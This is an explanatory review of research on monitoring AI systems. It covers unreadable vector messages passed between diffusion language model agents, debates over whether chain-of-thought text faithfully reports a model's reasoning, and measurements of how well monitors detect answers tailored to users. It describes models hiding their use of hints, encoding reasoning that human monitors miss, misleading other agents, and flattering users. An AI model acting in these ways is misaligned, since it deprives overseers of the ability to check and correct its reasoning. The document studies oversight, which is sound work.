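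*Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (Gazzaev, Muravyov and colleagues, 2026) found that content had much stronger effects. A diffusion language model starts with masked text and revises it repeatedly instead of writing from left to right. The researchers trained a small channel that compresses one agent's intermediate state into four vectors of 128 numbers and feeds them into another agent's revisions. This channel is the agents' only source of information about each other's evidence.

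In one test, a sender and a receiver each had one of the two facts needed to answer a science question. The receiver scored 72.6% with no message, 80.8% with the right messages and 46.8% with messages from a question that had a different answer. Extra computation alone could not explain the drop caused by the wrong messages. In a synthetic task, when the researchers changed a fact known only to the sender, the receiver chose the answer implied by the new fact in 72.9% of cases.

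The vectors in the science test may have carried an answer instead of a fact. During training, the researchers rewarded the channel for preserving the correct answer label, so the receiver may have learned to adopt the sender's choice. Text-based agents also sometimes copy a teammate's conclusion and ignore the reasons. The replacement test shows that the content mattered, but not whether it was an answer or a fact.

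The timing of exchanges also affected accuracy. On the science questions, a single exchange just before the decision reached 87.8%, better than four exchanges along the way. In another task, one agent knew which code it needed and the other had the table of codes. A late exchange gave 10.8% accuracy, while an earlier exchange in both directions gave 100%, because the second agent could not look up the code until it received the request. Researchers can therefore learn a good deal about such a system through interventions, even when they can't read the messages.

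In the text handoffs, a reviewer could find the sentence in which an agent named the wrong director, compare it with the source and correct it. With vectors, the reviewer can replace the whole message, which may reveal that the sender misled the receiver, but there is no sentence to correct. It is also much harder to separate a message's conclusion from its reasons. Gazzaev and colleagues warn that the vectors may still contain sensitive information, even though people cannot read them. They did not compare their channel with one that used text, so it is unclear how much accuracy a developer would gain by giving up readable messages.

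### Whether an incomplete account is still an explanation

In a paper first circulated in 2025, Barez and colleagues argue that a chain of thought is an explanation only if researchers verify it by other means. They set four requirements: changing a step should affect the conclusion, the conclusion should depend on the reasoning, the text should disclose every critical cause, and the reasoning should follow appropriate standards such as logical correctness. A chain has to identify the important causes and describe correctly how they led to the answer, but it need not report every internal operation.

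The fourth requirement, soundness, fits poorly with the others because a faithful record of bad reasoning would fail it. For this reason, Barez and colleagues concede that soundness is not strictly necessary, but they also describe all four requirements as jointly necessary. Their argument does not depend on resolving this, because the trigonometry derivation hides the role of the hint and so fails whether or not its logic is sound.

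They worry that people already rely on these texts. They used GPT-4o to classify excerpts from 1,000 papers about chain of thought, published between April 2024 and June 2025. In 21.7% of the papers, a central claim depended on the text being a faithful account of the model's reasoning. The same was true of 14 of the 35 papers on medical AI. The exact percentages are uncertain because a language model made the classifications, but the practice is evidently common.

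Zaman and Srivastava reply that a chain that omits a hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. To test whether omissions reflect selective reporting, they sampled up to 128 chains per question from three small models and calculated the chance that at least one of *k* chains would mention the hint. For Gemma-3-4B and the professor hint, this chance rose to nearly 90% at *k* = 16, but it barely rose for hints in tags or visual markers.

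That is some evidence that the model could have mentioned the professor, but weaker evidence about the chain a user actually receives. If each chain has a 10% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance of at least one mention in 16 attempts is 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or about 81%, even though nine chains in ten omit it. The chance of at least one mention also has to rise with more attempts unless it starts at zero or one. Their causal analysis supports the distinction better. It indicates that a hint can affect the answer partly by changing the reasoning in a chain that never mentions the hint. Such a chain contributes to the answer, but a reader still doesn't learn that the hint influenced it.

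Another reply is that faithfulness depends on the task. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reports that Emmons and colleagues and Sydney Von Arx of METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, found in 2025 that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well. A model can add 36 and 59 without writing anything, so its later description may have played no part in the calculation. If a problem requires more steps than the model can carry out internally, it has to write down intermediate results and use them. A monitor may then be able to detect what the model is doing, even if the text omits many smaller influences.

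Hidden-cue tests mostly examine cases where the model doesn't need written reasoning, since copying a hinted answer is easy and requires no plan. A model that conceals its use of a hint in a multiple-choice question might be unable to conceal a complicated scheme that it has to work out on the page, which is a good reason not to apply the 25% figure to every use of chain of thought. Concealment is more of a concern in grading essays or answering short medical questions, where a model may not need the text and a small bias can decide the result.

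A model's written steps may not be its actual reasoning, even on hard problems. Barez and colleagues cite competition maths problems on which models wrote illogical steps and still reached the right answer, perhaps because they remembered it. People may also misread text that a model needs to reach its answer. Earlier work described in *Lie to Me* showed that models can encode reasoning in wording whose meaning a human monitor would miss.

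Gema and colleagues measured how much the reasoning helped a monitor on their questions about preferences. They asked GPT-5.6-Luna to score how far each answer had been tailored to the user, then measured the probability that it would rank a tailored case above an untailored one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With the reasoning included, this probability was between 0.71 and 0.73. Removing the reasoning lowered it by only 0.01 to 0.02 when the cue came from the user, and made no detectable difference when the cue came from a tool. For GPT-4o mini, a weaker monitor, including the reasoning raised the probability by 0.02 to 0.03 in every condition. Most of what either monitor could detect was already visible in the prompt and the answer.

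These questions did not require written reasoning, so the result is compatible with the reply from Emmons, Von Arx and others. It suggests that the benefit of reading a chain of thought has to be measured for each kind of task. That benefit may also change as models improve. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, had become harder to monitor. If stronger models can solve more problems without writing out intermediate results, there will be fewer tasks where the text is informative because the model has to write it.
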